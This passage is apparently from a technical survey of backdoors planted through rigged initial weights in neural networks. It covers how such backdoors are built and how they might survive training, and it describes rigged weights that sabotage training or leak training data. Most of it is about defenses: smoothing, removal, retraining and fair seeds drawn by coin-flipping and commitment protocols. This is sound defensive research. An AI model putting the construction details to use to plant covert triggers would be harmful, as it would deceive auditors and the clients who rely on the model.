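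The two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of solutions, as algebraic symmetry guarantees in some number-theoretic constructions. Here the number of solutions, N(A), varies, and most of the proof shows that it varies little. For small κ, a given row satisfies the bound with probability about 0.8κ, so the average number of solutions is about 2^n(0.8κ)^m. With 100 inputs, 10 outputs and κ = 0.002, this is about 136. Solutions become rare when κ falls below roughly 2^(−n/m), and the theorem sets κ to a constant multiple of that threshold.

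Fluctuations in N(A) come from pairs of sign vectors whose outputs are correlated. Almost perpendicular pairs contribute the most because, although each is only weakly correlated, they far outnumber neighboring pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total effect and conclude that the total variation distance between rigged and honest matrices is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The rest of the training treats both matrices the same way, so the distance between the finished networks is no larger.

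This distance tends to zero if the number of inputs grows faster than the number of outputs. An auditor can get almost all of the advantage this distance allows by adding up the squares of the weights. A rigged row has almost no component along z, so the sum for a rigged matrix is lower by about m on average. For 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the expected sum is 200,704 for an honest matrix and about 200,448 for a rigged one, with a standard deviation of 634. If a matrix is equally likely to be honest or rigged, an auditor who uses this test on it guesses right about 58% of the time. If the trainer rigged 25 independent networks of this size, the auditor could pool the sums and be right about 84% of the time. The statistical guarantee therefore suits a trainer who plants few backdoors, in layers that compress heavily.

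### Why nobody else can find such a vector

At the threshold, honest matrices also contain sign vectors that nearly cancel in every row. Finding one is much harder than planting one. In their 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues analyze two efficient methods:

- The online method goes through the columns of A one at a time. It adds or subtracts each column, whichever keeps the running total shorter.
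- Kernel rounding solves Av = 0, scales the solution to the permitted range and rounds every entry to an integer.

Results can be compared by dividing ‖Ax‖ by √m‖x‖, the typical size of ‖Ax‖ when x is unrelated to A. When the entries of x can be any integers from −B to B, the two methods together reach a ratio of √(m/n)/B, up to logarithmic factors. The smallest ratio that any such vector has is about (2B + 1)^(−n/m). With ten times as many inputs as outputs (n = 10m) and B = 1, ignoring constants, the methods reach 0.32, while the smallest ratio is 0.00002.

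Two kinds of evidence suggest that better algorithms don't exist, though they still might. The first is the overlap gap property, a result about how solutions are spread out. It rules out better algorithms among those whose output changes little when the matrix changes a little, a class that includes the online method. The second covers every efficient algorithm, but it relies on the hardness of CLWE, the problem that also hides the cosine backdoor.

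Suppose someone can find a small integer vector x that makes Ax tiny. Take the columns a_j of A as the vectors in a CLWE problem, each paired with a number t_j that is either random or equal to ⟨s, a_j⟩ + e_j (mod 1). Multiply each t_j by x_j and add up. If the pairs have the hidden structure, the total is

⟨s, Ax⟩ + Σ x_j e_j (mod 1),

which lies close to a whole number because Ax and the errors are both small. With random t_j it could be anywhere. A collision finder would therefore solve CLWE, and through it the worst-case lattice problems. The step works only if the x_j are integers, because multiplying by a fraction would scramble a number known only up to a whole number.

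The lattice argument excludes values well below 1/(B√n), but the known algorithms only get down to √(m/n)/B, which is larger by a factor of √m. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) nearly closes this gap for sign vectors, again assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard, but its proof requires far more inputs than outputs. It is an open question whether hardness extends to matrices with, say, three times as many inputs as outputs.

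The lattice assumption itself has not been broken. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on ordinary, unstructured Learning With Errors that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where n is the dimension of that problem. This is slightly less than exponential, but far from the polynomial time that would undermine the backdoor's security.

All this concerns honest matrices, but a suspicious client may hold a rigged one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that if strong collisions are hard to find in honest matrices, they are also hard to find in rigged ones. A method that found them in rigged matrices with probability p would find them in honest ones with probability at least about p². A success rate of 1% on rigged matrices would therefore imply a rate of at least about 1 in 10,000 on honest ones, which would violate the assumption.

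### How much the key is worth

In this construction, the backdoor's strength is a ratio of output differences: the attacker's smallest divided by the key holder's largest. For a network of depth d, whose leaky ReLUs have slope α on negative numbers, it is at least of order

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here γ limits how unevenly each later layer may stretch different directions, and ε is any positive constant. The exponential term dominates if the first layer compresses enough. For example, with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, 2^(n/m) is about 10^30. If there are ten layers with slope 0.01 and γ = 2, and we ignore constants and the ε, the square roots reduce this to 10^27, the slopes reduce it further to 10^7, and the uneven stretching finally reduces it to about 25,000.

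The formula gives no guarantee for layers that compress only moderately. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, 2^(n/m) is about 8, and dividing that by √n · √m = 448 gives about 0.02, far below 1.

### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues chose those dimensions for their demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. They avoided a classifier because its ten outputs would have required another compressing layer. An extra penalty during training kept the later layers from distorting distances.

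A linear classifier on the embedding reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. To make the effect larger, the experimenters added a multiple of z to each picture. They first made the pictures grayer to keep every pixel in the permitted range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer together in the embedding than two different ankle boots are. They did not calculate how detectable the backdoor was at this size.

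A second experiment measured how well search algorithms compete with the planted vector. It used a single layer with 100 inputs and a much smaller κ, about 10^−9. The table gives the length of Az for the best vector each method found, on a common scale:

| Outputs | Planted vector | Shortest column of A | Online method | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
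| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10^9. The advantage over the online method, the best competitor in each row, is 200 to 400 million.

This advantage requires giving up the statistical guarantee. An honest matrix with 100 inputs and 10 outputs contains, on average, fewer than 10^−60 sign vectors as good as the planted one. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore try all 2^100 sign vectors, find z and know that the matrix was rigged. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider it plausible that no efficient test can tell a rigged matrix from an honest one, but they have not proved it.

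Lattice reduction is the most obvious threat, because it searches for unusually short vectors in a lattice, and z is one when κ is extremely small. In tests with up to 50 inputs, the standard LLL algorithm failed to find z as long as κ was not too small. Beyond 50, Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail. But an attacker can calculate with more digits or use BKZ, a stronger method of the same family. So although the table is good evidence that simple searches fail, it is weak evidence that a matrix of this size would withstand an expert in lattice attacks.

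### What a fair draw takes away

If the trainer has no influence over A, it cannot build the matrix around a vector it already knows. At the threshold, a sign vector chosen in advance works for a fairly drawn matrix with a probability of about 2^−n, or 10^−30 for 100 inputs. The trainer would have to search for a collision after the draw, like everyone else, and the lattice argument says that it would not find a comparable one in any feasible time. (A seed that stays in use for years gives an attacker longer to search.)

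A fairly drawn matrix at the threshold has about as many collisions as a rigged one, and no choice of seed gets rid of them. A fair draw only prevents the trainer from knowing where they are. That is enough to stop this backdoor, since a trigger that nobody can find does no harm. But a fair draw leaves most of the danger in the cosine network, because anyone can change that network's answer with a few random shifts.

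Without a fair draw, the client cannot disable a planted key by averaging the network's answers over random noise, a defense that Vafa discusses for backdoors in general. If the client adds the same noise to x and to x + z, the first layer's outputs still differ by exactly Az, so every pair of noisy copies collides and the averages do too. This smoothing doesn't help because it makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input, and the backdoor exploits a lack of sensitivity.

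Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the planted vector, as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an all-zero input. Nobody else could have produced such a vector. Others can copy the proof once z is public, but a zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer show that it knows z without revealing it. If the client chooses the seed, the trainer loses this proof of ownership as well as the backdoor.

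Whoever supplies the matrix has the same power. A verifier who sent the trainer the finished matrix could have planted z in it and kept the key. If the verifier sends only a short seed, and an agreed cryptographic generator expands it into A, the verifier cannot build the matrix around a chosen vector either.

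## Whether rigged initial weights survive training

The keys for cosine, ReLU and compressing networks all depend on a random layer that training leaves unchanged, whereas training usually changes every weight of a deep network or language model. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights that still works after gradient descent. Follow-up work in 2026 has not settled the question. Collins and colleagues did not test persistence in their cosine networks, though they say this requires only more experiments, not new theory. Other recent constructions plant backdoors in ordinary deep networks by altering the weights after training.

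### What the proofs still imply

Training cannot make a hidden backdoor easier to detect. The argument for cosine networks also applies here. If a test could detect the backdoor in the trained network, anyone could check starting weights of unknown origin by running the agreed training on them and then applying the test.

Starting weights that pass every efficient test therefore cannot slow training or do any other damage that an outsider can measure. Any harm they do must depend on a secret, such as a backdoor key.

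The key is much less certain to work after training. The cosine key works only while its inner product with each feature's weights stays close to a half-integer. With Collins and colleagues' key, random changes of about 0.04 to weights with a standard deviation of 1 typically shift that inner product by a quarter. Adding the key then changes the feature but no longer reverses it. The key in Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment with 100 inputs is even more sensitive to such changes. It leaves a remainder of at most about 10^−8 in each row, and random changes of 0.001 to the weights would raise that to about 0.01.

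Some keys could survive training because very wide networks can learn while each weight hardly moves. Gradient descent also never changes a first-layer weight whose input is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in pictures with black borders. A trainer who knows the data could confine a cosine key to these weights, where it would stay exact however long training lasted. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would spoil the key. A client could also defend against this by discarding inputs that never vary.

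Even if a key survives training, it may not work in a deep network. In a network with one hidden layer, reversing the first layer's features reverses the answer, but further nonlinear layers break that link. Language models also take tokens (words or fragments of words) as input rather than numbers that can be changed slightly, so an attacker cannot add a small secret vector to a prompt.

### How much of its start a trained network keeps

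Experiments with honestly chosen starting weights show that training erases some of their properties and keeps others. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the starting weights of image classifiers by different factors and measured how much the factor affected final accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent and small steps, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points. It vanished with a well-tuned combination of larger steps, momentum, weight decay and augmentation.

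A trainer who wanted rigged weights to last would prefer small steps and little weight decay, so an agreement about the seed should fix these settings too. But Das and colleagues varied only the overall scale of the initial weights, and training settings that erase the scale might still preserve a pattern in a hidden direction.

Language models keep finer traces of their seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, a single token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the longest sequences, compared with about 0.002% if all tokens were equally likely. Another seed favored a different token. Traces of these preferences survive extensive training, and a fingerprinting method can use them to tell apart models that differ only in their initialization.

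*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models trained on the same data in the same order, but from different starting weights, produced distinguishable outputs. The outputs became more alike as training went from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. These traces of the starting weights make a persistent backdoor somewhat more plausible, but recognizing a model from statistics over many outputs is far easier than controlling its answer to one chosen input.

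### Starting weights that do harm

Rigged starting weights can damage networks that train all their layers. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) drew weights honestly and then rearranged them. In one layer they moved the negative weights into the upper rows, so that half the units received negative sums and their ReLUs output zero. In the next layer they placed the negative weights where they would multiply the remaining positive outputs, so that the whole layer output zero. A network with no active units cannot learn, so they shifted the pattern slightly to keep a few units active.

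This method held accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to at most 50%, compared with over 98% normally. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%. The attack needs careful adjustment, because ten active units were enough for a network to learn the digits with normal accuracy. A milder rearrangement often only delayed training, because networks that could still update their weights recovered.

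The rearranged weights pass any test that ignores their order, because their values are unchanged, but tests that consider order can detect the rearrangement. The probability that a fair draw would split a 10 × 10 matrix into lower-valued and higher-valued halves in this way is about 10^−29. An auditor could also average each row, since the average of a row of 784 negative weights lies about 22 standard errors below zero. The practical danger is that nobody inspects the weights. Grosse and colleagues reviewed 115 relevant questions about failing networks on programming forums and found only one answer that would have pointed toward the attack.

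Starting weights can also be chosen to expose training data. In federated learning, many data holders train a shared model and send only their corrections to a central server, which supplies the starting weights. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest server can choose first-layer weights so that many units each respond to only one example in a batch. The correction to such a unit's weights is that example x multiplied by some number c, and the correction to its bias is c, so the server can divide the first by the second to recover x. To make units respond so rarely, the server makes negative weights outweigh positive ones, an imbalance that averaging the layer's weights can reveal.

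In 2024 Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr achieved something similar in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. They built units that each store one training example in their weights and then switch off. Testing the weights for randomness would not help, because even untampered weights are not random when fine-tuning begins. A fair seed for the fine-tuning run would not remove the planted units either.

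In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, given a suitably built network and starting weights. The starting weights encode the algorithm, and the training steps execute it. So there is no general guarantee that training erases what someone puts into the starting weights, though weights that encode an algorithm look nothing like independent random draws.

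All these harmful initial weights would fail a test for randomness. Rigged weights that provably pass such a test have been shown to work only in untrained layers. To persist undetected, a backdoor would have to both survive training and pass the test.

### Training the delivered model further

A client who had no control over the seed can keep training the network on its own data in the hope of disrupting any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail completely. They take three copies of a network N whose units output 0 or 1, and add a final unit that outputs their majority vote. The new network computes the same function as N.

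Changing one weight in one of the three copies can alter only that copy's output, and the other two still decide the vote. The final unit also tolerates a change to any one of its own weights. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero. Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to these derivatives, so it never changes the network, whatever data or error measure the client uses.

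This theorem shows less of a practical threat than it seems to. Units that jump between 0 and 1 have zero derivatives almost everywhere even without copies, which is why trainers rarely use them with gradient descent. A client would notice that training has no effect and could find the three copies in the weights. The trainer makes the copies after training, so the theorem also does not show that a backdoor in the starting weights can survive training.

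The backdoor that checks for a digital signature is a more realistic case. Ordinary examples never contain a valid signature, so the units that check for one stay inactive and receive no corrections. More generally, further training on clean data may barely change the parts of a network that those data do not activate. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) found in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that fine-tuning did not consistently weaken backdoors edited into finished weights.

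The client could instead replace every weight with fresh random numbers and train again. In an experiment described in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), this cut the success rate of a backdoor stored in the weights to below 2%, while a backdoor built into the architecture still had a 96.2% success rate. But retraining from scratch requires the work that the client hired a trainer to avoid.

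### Averaging over noisy inputs

Smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the client uses the model. The smoothed score h̃(x) is the average of h over copies of x with normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. For scores between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − y‖.

This holds even if a malicious trainer designed h. The noisy copies of x and y form two overlapping clouds, and the averages can differ only because of the parts that do not overlap. If the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the d-dimensional inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error.

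In the example, L is d^(−3/4), the original error is ε and σ is εd^(1/4). The smoothed model's error is at most 3ε, and an attacker must flip on the order of √d binary inputs to change the score substantially. The constants make this guarantee weak at realistic sizes. With ε = 0.05 and inputs of 0 or 1, the model needs about nine billion inputs before the bound covers a single flipped input.

The lecture notes from Vafa's course give a sharper result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 for classifiers. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the majority answer, that answer stays the same within a distance

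R = σΦ^(−1)(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 1.16 if p is 0.99, but only 0.13 if p is 0.6. The client can estimate p for each input by querying the model.

Smoothing fails against the cosine backdoor because noise too weak to block the key already ruins the classifier. In the network with 64 inputs, noise with σ = 0.1 shrinks a typical feature to about three millionths of its size, while the key has length 6.3. Smoothing also fails if the trainer corrupts the model's answers throughout the neighborhood of a chosen input, because the smoothed answer is then stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this corruption hardly affects overall accuracy.

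### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper avoids this weakness by querying the model at random points that may be far from the input. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each query on its own looks random, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if someone sabotaged the program on exactly x and y.

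The same method works when the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree k over a finite number system. The client draws a random line through the input x*, queries the model at k + 1 other points on it, fits a one-variable polynomial to the answers and evaluates it at x*. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of all inputs, the result is correct with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the process raises that probability. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients to learn, but each line needs only four queries.

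With real numbers, evenly spaced points on a line would not have the right distribution. In a high-dimensional ball, for example, almost all the volume lies near the surface, but much of a line through the center lies deep inside. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this with a sampling method that makes each query, taken alone, look like an ordinary input.

Their definition of security requires the corrected answers to be nearly the same as those of a simulator that has access to clean data but never sees the delivered model. This must hold for every input, including one the attacker chose, so the trainer has almost no influence over any individual answer. The corrected model must also be accurate, and correcting it must take fewer resources than learning from scratch.

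They achieve this when the correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For suitable tasks, the method would also defeat keys that make different inputs produce the same output, which smoothing cannot do. The client need not trust the model or see its weights, but it must know that the correct answers have the required structure. The paper also shows that no such method can work for every data distribution.

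Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two co-authors studied a different version in 2024. In their game, the attacker chooses the correct function and the data distribution, but the input is random, and the defender has to recover the correct answer. They found that defense is possible for some classes of functions but not others. As of April 2026, Vafa's course still listed as open what structure is needed for removal and whether natural language has such structure.

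### What a fair seed adds

With a fair seed, the client doesn't need to know whether rigged initial weights survive training, because the trainer cannot fit the starting weights to a key. This defense requires no limit on the size of the alteration and no knowledge of the correct function, and it works equally well for a loan classifier and a language model. However, it covers only attacks through the random numbers, and only if the trainer proves that it used the numbers generated from the seed.

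Smoothing and removal apply to backdoors from any source, including poisoned data and edited weights. Smoothing can also reduce natural fragility, which remains even with a fair seed. A bank whose correct loan decisions follow a shallow decision tree might therefore benefit more from removal than from a certified seed. For a language model, nobody knows how to carry out removal, and further training has no guarantee, so controlling the seed is the only one of these measures backed by a proof.

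## Drawing the seed jointly by coin flipping

In the simplest protocol, the verifier generates the random numbers and sends them to the trainer in a single message. This prevents the trainer from fitting the numbers to a key. However, a verifier who sends finished matrices can fit those to a key, for instance with Bogdanov and colleagues' method for compressing layers. This matters little if only the verifier relies on the model. But if a regulator supplies the matrix for a network that a bank uses, one of the regulator's employees could sell the key.

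Sending only a short seed for an agreed generator prevents this, as long as neither party designed the generator. The verifier could still try many seeds, but would be no more likely than a trainer to find one that fits a key.

A verifier could misuse a seed in other ways. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets a company prove that it trained a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any single example. An auditor who chose the noise could bias the training and blame the company for the result, and could also use the noise to infer things about the private training data. The company and the auditor therefore draw the seed together, using a coin-flipping method from 1981.

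### Blum's coin flip

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Neither would trust a toss that only the other can see. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that f(x) matches the value he received.

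The value f(x) is a commitment: it fixes Alice's choice without showing it, so that she can reveal the choice later but not change it. Modern commitments usually rely on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any string into 256 bits that look random. With such a function H, a trainer and a verifier can draw a 256-bit seed in four steps:

1. The trainer picks 256 random bits, r₁, and a second random string of the same length, k. It sends the verifier the commitment c = H(r₁, k).
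2. The verifier picks 256 random bits, r₂, and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer opens the commitment by sending r₁ and k. The verifier hashes them and checks that the result is c.
4. Both compute the seed, r₁ XOR r₂. The XOR of two strings has a 0 wherever their bits are equal and a 1 wherever they differ.

With 8 bits instead of 256, the trainer might commit to r₁ = 10110010, and the verifier might reply with r₂ = 01101100. The seed is then 11011110. To get the seed 00000000, the trainer would have needed r₁ = 01101100, but it had to commit before it saw r₂.

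The seed is fair if at least one party is honest. For any fixed r₁, each possible seed comes from exactly one r₂, so if an honest verifier draws r₂ at random, all seeds are equally likely. This requires the commitment to be binding, meaning that the trainer cannot find a different r₁ that also matches c. If only the trainer is honest, the same argument applies with r₁ drawn at random, provided that the verifier cannot choose r₂ based on r₁. The commitment must therefore also be hiding, meaning that the verifier cannot learn anything useful about r₁ from c. The extra string k helps hide r₁. Without it, a verifier in the 8-bit example could hash all 256 possible values of r₁ and see which one gives c.

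Blum doubted that any function f hides every property of x, and built his full protocol on squares. Alice and Bob use a number n that is the product of two large primes, each with a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Every square modulo n then has roots of two kinds, equally many of each, and a quick calculation shows which kind a given root is. Alice picks a root and sends its square, and Bob guesses the kind. With n = 21, she might pick 2 and send 4. The roots of 4 are 2 and 19, of one kind, and 5 and 16, of the other. Bob cannot tell which kind she picked, however much computing power he has. To cheat, Alice would need roots of both kinds, and anyone who has those can factor n. With the roots 5 and 2, for example, the difference is 3, which is a factor of 21.

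The parties should settle everything else before drawing the seed, because a trainer who can still change the data after learning the seed could fit the data to it. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' system, the company commits to its training data first.

In their protocol, the company also skips step 3. It keeps its half of the seed secret and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the training used the right seed. The auditor signs r₂ together with a hash of the commitment, so the company cannot later claim that it received a different value.

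In *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), the trainer draws the seed without the verifier, computing r₂ by hashing its own commitment together with details of the run. It knows all these inputs in advance, so it can privately try many values of r₁ and publish only the commitment it likes best. To counter this, *VeriDP* recommends logging the commitment publicly before training and adding outside randomness. Logging alone does not prevent the private trials, but adding outside randomness does if that randomness appears only after the trainer has logged its commitment. A more important gap for backdoors in the starting weights is that the trainer commits to those weights but does not have to derive them from the seed, so it could still rig them.

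### Refusing to finish

After step 2, only the trainer knows the seed. If it dislikes the seed, it can stop the protocol and claim that its machine crashed. Suppose half of all seeds would suit the trainer. If the parties start again whenever it stops, one restart raises its chance of getting a suitable seed from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second raises the chance to 7/8. If the verifier instead draws the new seed alone after the first stop, the trainer's chance is still 3/4.

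The parties can swap roles, so that the verifier commits and the trainer replies. The verifier, rather than the trainer, then learns the seed first and can abort. This is better if the trainer has more to gain from a particular seed, but it is unsuitable for differential privacy, where the verifier must not know the seed.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol can eliminate bias if the honest party must always end up with a bit. In any r-round protocol in which honest parties always agree, one party can bias the other's bit by at least 1/(8r + 2). The cheating party only has to follow the protocol and choose when to stop, so its behavior looks like an ordinary breakdown.

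The proof considers each party's fallback bit at each point in the protocol, which is the bit it would output if the other party stopped responding. Before any messages are sent, the two fallback bits are independent, so if they are fair they agree with probability 1/2. At the end they always agree. The parties update these bits 2r times in total, so at least one update must raise the probability of agreement by at least 1/(4r).

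Suppose that at this update B's fallback bit changes from b to b′ because of a message from A, whose own bit is a. A can stop before sending the message, which leaves B with b, or just after, which leaves B with b′. To push B's result toward 0, A sends the message if a = 0 and withholds it if a = 1. To push it toward 1, A does the opposite. The biases of these two strategies add up to

Pr(a = b′) − Pr(a = b) ≥ 1/(4r),

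so at least one of them is 1/(8r) or more. Cleve's slightly smaller figure allows for fallback bits that are unfair from the start. Stronger cryptography does not help, because A uses only values that the honest program computes anyway. Reducing the bias to 2^−40, about one in a trillion, would take at least 137 billion rounds.

For more than two decades, the best protocols known had much more bias than Cleve's lower bound. One of them repeats Blum's flip r times and takes the majority. A party that breaks off can bias only one flip, which matters only if the others are tied. With 101 flips, the other 100 are tied about 8% of the time. The chance of a tie, and therefore the bias, shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, whereas Cleve's bound shrinks as 1/r.

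Moran, Naor and Segev (2016), in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, closed this gap by hiding when the result appears. In a simplified version, a trusted dealer secretly picks one of the r rounds. In each round before it, the two parties receive fresh, independent random bits. From the chosen round on, both receive the final bit. If one party quits, the other outputs the bit it received in the previous round. Quitting therefore helps only in the chosen round, when the quitter has seen the final bit and the other party still has an old one. The quitter cannot recognize that round.

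In the full protocol, the parties do the dealer's job themselves, and the bias is at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. The method can also draw a whole seed at once. With 100 rounds, ignoring the constant, the advantage in distinguishing the result from a perfectly fair draw is at most about 0.5%. The protocol requires a stronger cryptographic tool, oblivious transfer, which lets someone receive one of two messages without the sender learning which. According to *On the Black-Box Complexity of Optimally-Fair Coin Tossing*, a bias of order 1/√r requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

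### Why a contract needs only the simple protocol

Cleve's theorem assumes that the honest party must output a bit whatever the other party does. As Moran and colleagues note, Blum's protocol is sufficient if the honest party may stop without a result. A client who orders a model can usually stop, because the contract can make training, certification and payment conditional on a completed draw. A trainer who refuses to open its commitment then loses the job instead of gaining another draw.

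Blum anticipated that a participant who dislikes the result might dispute it, for example by claiming that the other never sent his bits. In his protocol, Alice and Bob sign their messages, and either can take the other to a judge, which he suggests could be a computer. The judge collects the signed messages and forces the parties to complete the protocol. In a training contract, the trainer would sign its commitment c, the verifier would sign r₂ together with c, and the trainer would have to open the commitment by a deadline.

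A trainer may lose r₁ to a machine failure before opening the commitment. The contract can then allow a new draw, as long as a log shared with the client records it. After two restarts the trainer has had at most three draws, so it is at most three times as likely to have obtained any particular kind of seed. How much that helps a cheating trainer depends on how rare such seeds are. Once the commitment is open, there is no good reason for another draw, because a trainer whose computer fails during training can start again with the same seed.

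The log should track the model rather than the contract, because otherwise a trainer could cancel a contract after seeing the seed and sign another for the same work under a different company name.

### Several servers

A trainer and a verifier who collude can choose any seed and write a matching record afterwards, so their coin flip gives no assurance to someone who trusts neither of them, such as a customer of the bank. One remedy Goldwasser and colleagues name is to have several servers flip the coins, assuming at least one of them is honest. Different organizations could run the servers, such as a university, a regulator and a consumer group.

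In the simplest version, commit-and-reveal, each server publishes a commitment to 256 random bits. Once all the commitments have been published, the servers open them and XOR the strings to get the seed. If every server opens its commitment, one honest server is enough to make the seed fair, because its string is random and the others committed to theirs without knowing it.

A dishonest server could copy an honest server's commitment, wait for the honest server to open it and then repeat the opening. The two strings would be identical, so their XOR would be zero, cancelling the honest server's contribution. Including each server's name in the string it hashes prevents this.

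Servers can also refuse to open their commitments. Suppose that five of six servers collude and that the seed is computed from whichever strings are revealed. The five can wait for the honest server to open its commitment, then compute the seed that would result from revealing each subset of their own strings. This gives them 2^5 = 32 seeds to choose from. If the rules instead require every server to open, a single dishonest server can block the draw indefinitely.

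Secret sharing lets the other servers recover a withheld string. In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, a server hides its secret as the constant term of a random polynomial and gives each server the polynomial's value at a different point. For example, with three servers, a secret of 7 and arithmetic modulo 11, the polynomial could be the line 7 + 3x. The shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Anyone with two shares can compute the line and its constant term, 7, but a single share is compatible with all eleven possible secrets.

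To draw the seed, the servers first publish commitments to their strings, then distribute shares of the strings, and finally open the commitments. If a server does not open its commitment, the others combine their shares to reconstruct its string. The servers must check that the shares they receive are consistent with the commitment, since a dishonest server could hand out useless ones. With five servers and a threshold of three shares, two dishonest servers can neither learn the seed early nor prevent the others from finishing.

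This works only if most of the servers are honest. Three dishonest servers out of five could reconstruct the honest strings from their shares before distributing shares of their own, and then decide which of the three should drop out. They could not replace the strings they had committed to, so they would still have only a few seeds to choose from. If the servers distributed shares before everyone had committed, a dishonest majority could reconstruct the honest strings and then choose any seed they wanted.

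Other coin-flipping schemes share this need for an honest majority. Cleve extended the impossibility proof to any number of participants when at least half may be dishonest, and cited protocols with negligible bias when fewer than half are dishonest. For many years, the best known protocol that tolerates any number of dishonest participants was one from 1985. Its bias is of order t/√m for t participants and m rounds, according to *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021).

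Some protocols for many participants rely on assumptions about the network instead of cryptographic ones. *An Unbiased Global Coin Flipping Protocol on Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yoda, Okabe and Kanazawa) describes a completely unbiased flip that tolerates a limited number of corrupted processors, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. The protocol requires a channel between every pair of processors that the adversary cannot tap, and a synchronous network, so that processors notice a missing message within a known time.

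### Assumptions and costs

| Protocol | The seed is fair if | Who must be online | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends a seed | the verifier is honest | verifier and trainer, briefly | 1 |
| Blum's coin flip | one party is honest and both finish | both parties throughout | 3 |
| Commit-and-reveal with n servers | one server is honest and all finish | all servers throughout | 2n |
| Commit-and-reveal with secret sharing | most servers are honest | all servers at first, most of them at the end | 2n, plus n(n − 1) private shares |

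All four protocols also need a sound generator, and the last three need a secure commitment. Apart from signatures, the messages in Blum's flip total 128 bytes, and each party computes one hash. Ten servers would publish 960 bytes and exchange 90 private shares, which is still negligible work compared with training even a small network. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' experiments, training the most accurate model, a simple image classifier, and proving that the company had trained it correctly took about 100 hours. Almost all of the technical work in certifying a seed is therefore proving that the trainer used it.

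The main difficulty with the draw is organizational, because someone has to run the servers, protect their secrets and make sure they respond on time. A client who cannot arrange this can take r₂ from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times.

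## Public randomness and seeds computed from the data

A coin flip between Snoogle and the bank gives the bank's customers no assurance, because the two could have colluded. If the seed instead comes from a public source, or is computed from the training data by a fixed rule, outsiders can recompute it from the records.

### Randomness beacons

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a beacon since 2013. Every minute it publishes a "pulse" of 512 random bits with the time, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse. NIST cannot replace an old pulse without detection, because the hashes in all later pulses would no longer match. A trainer and a client can agree on Monday to use the pulse from noon on Wednesday, and anyone can look it up afterwards.

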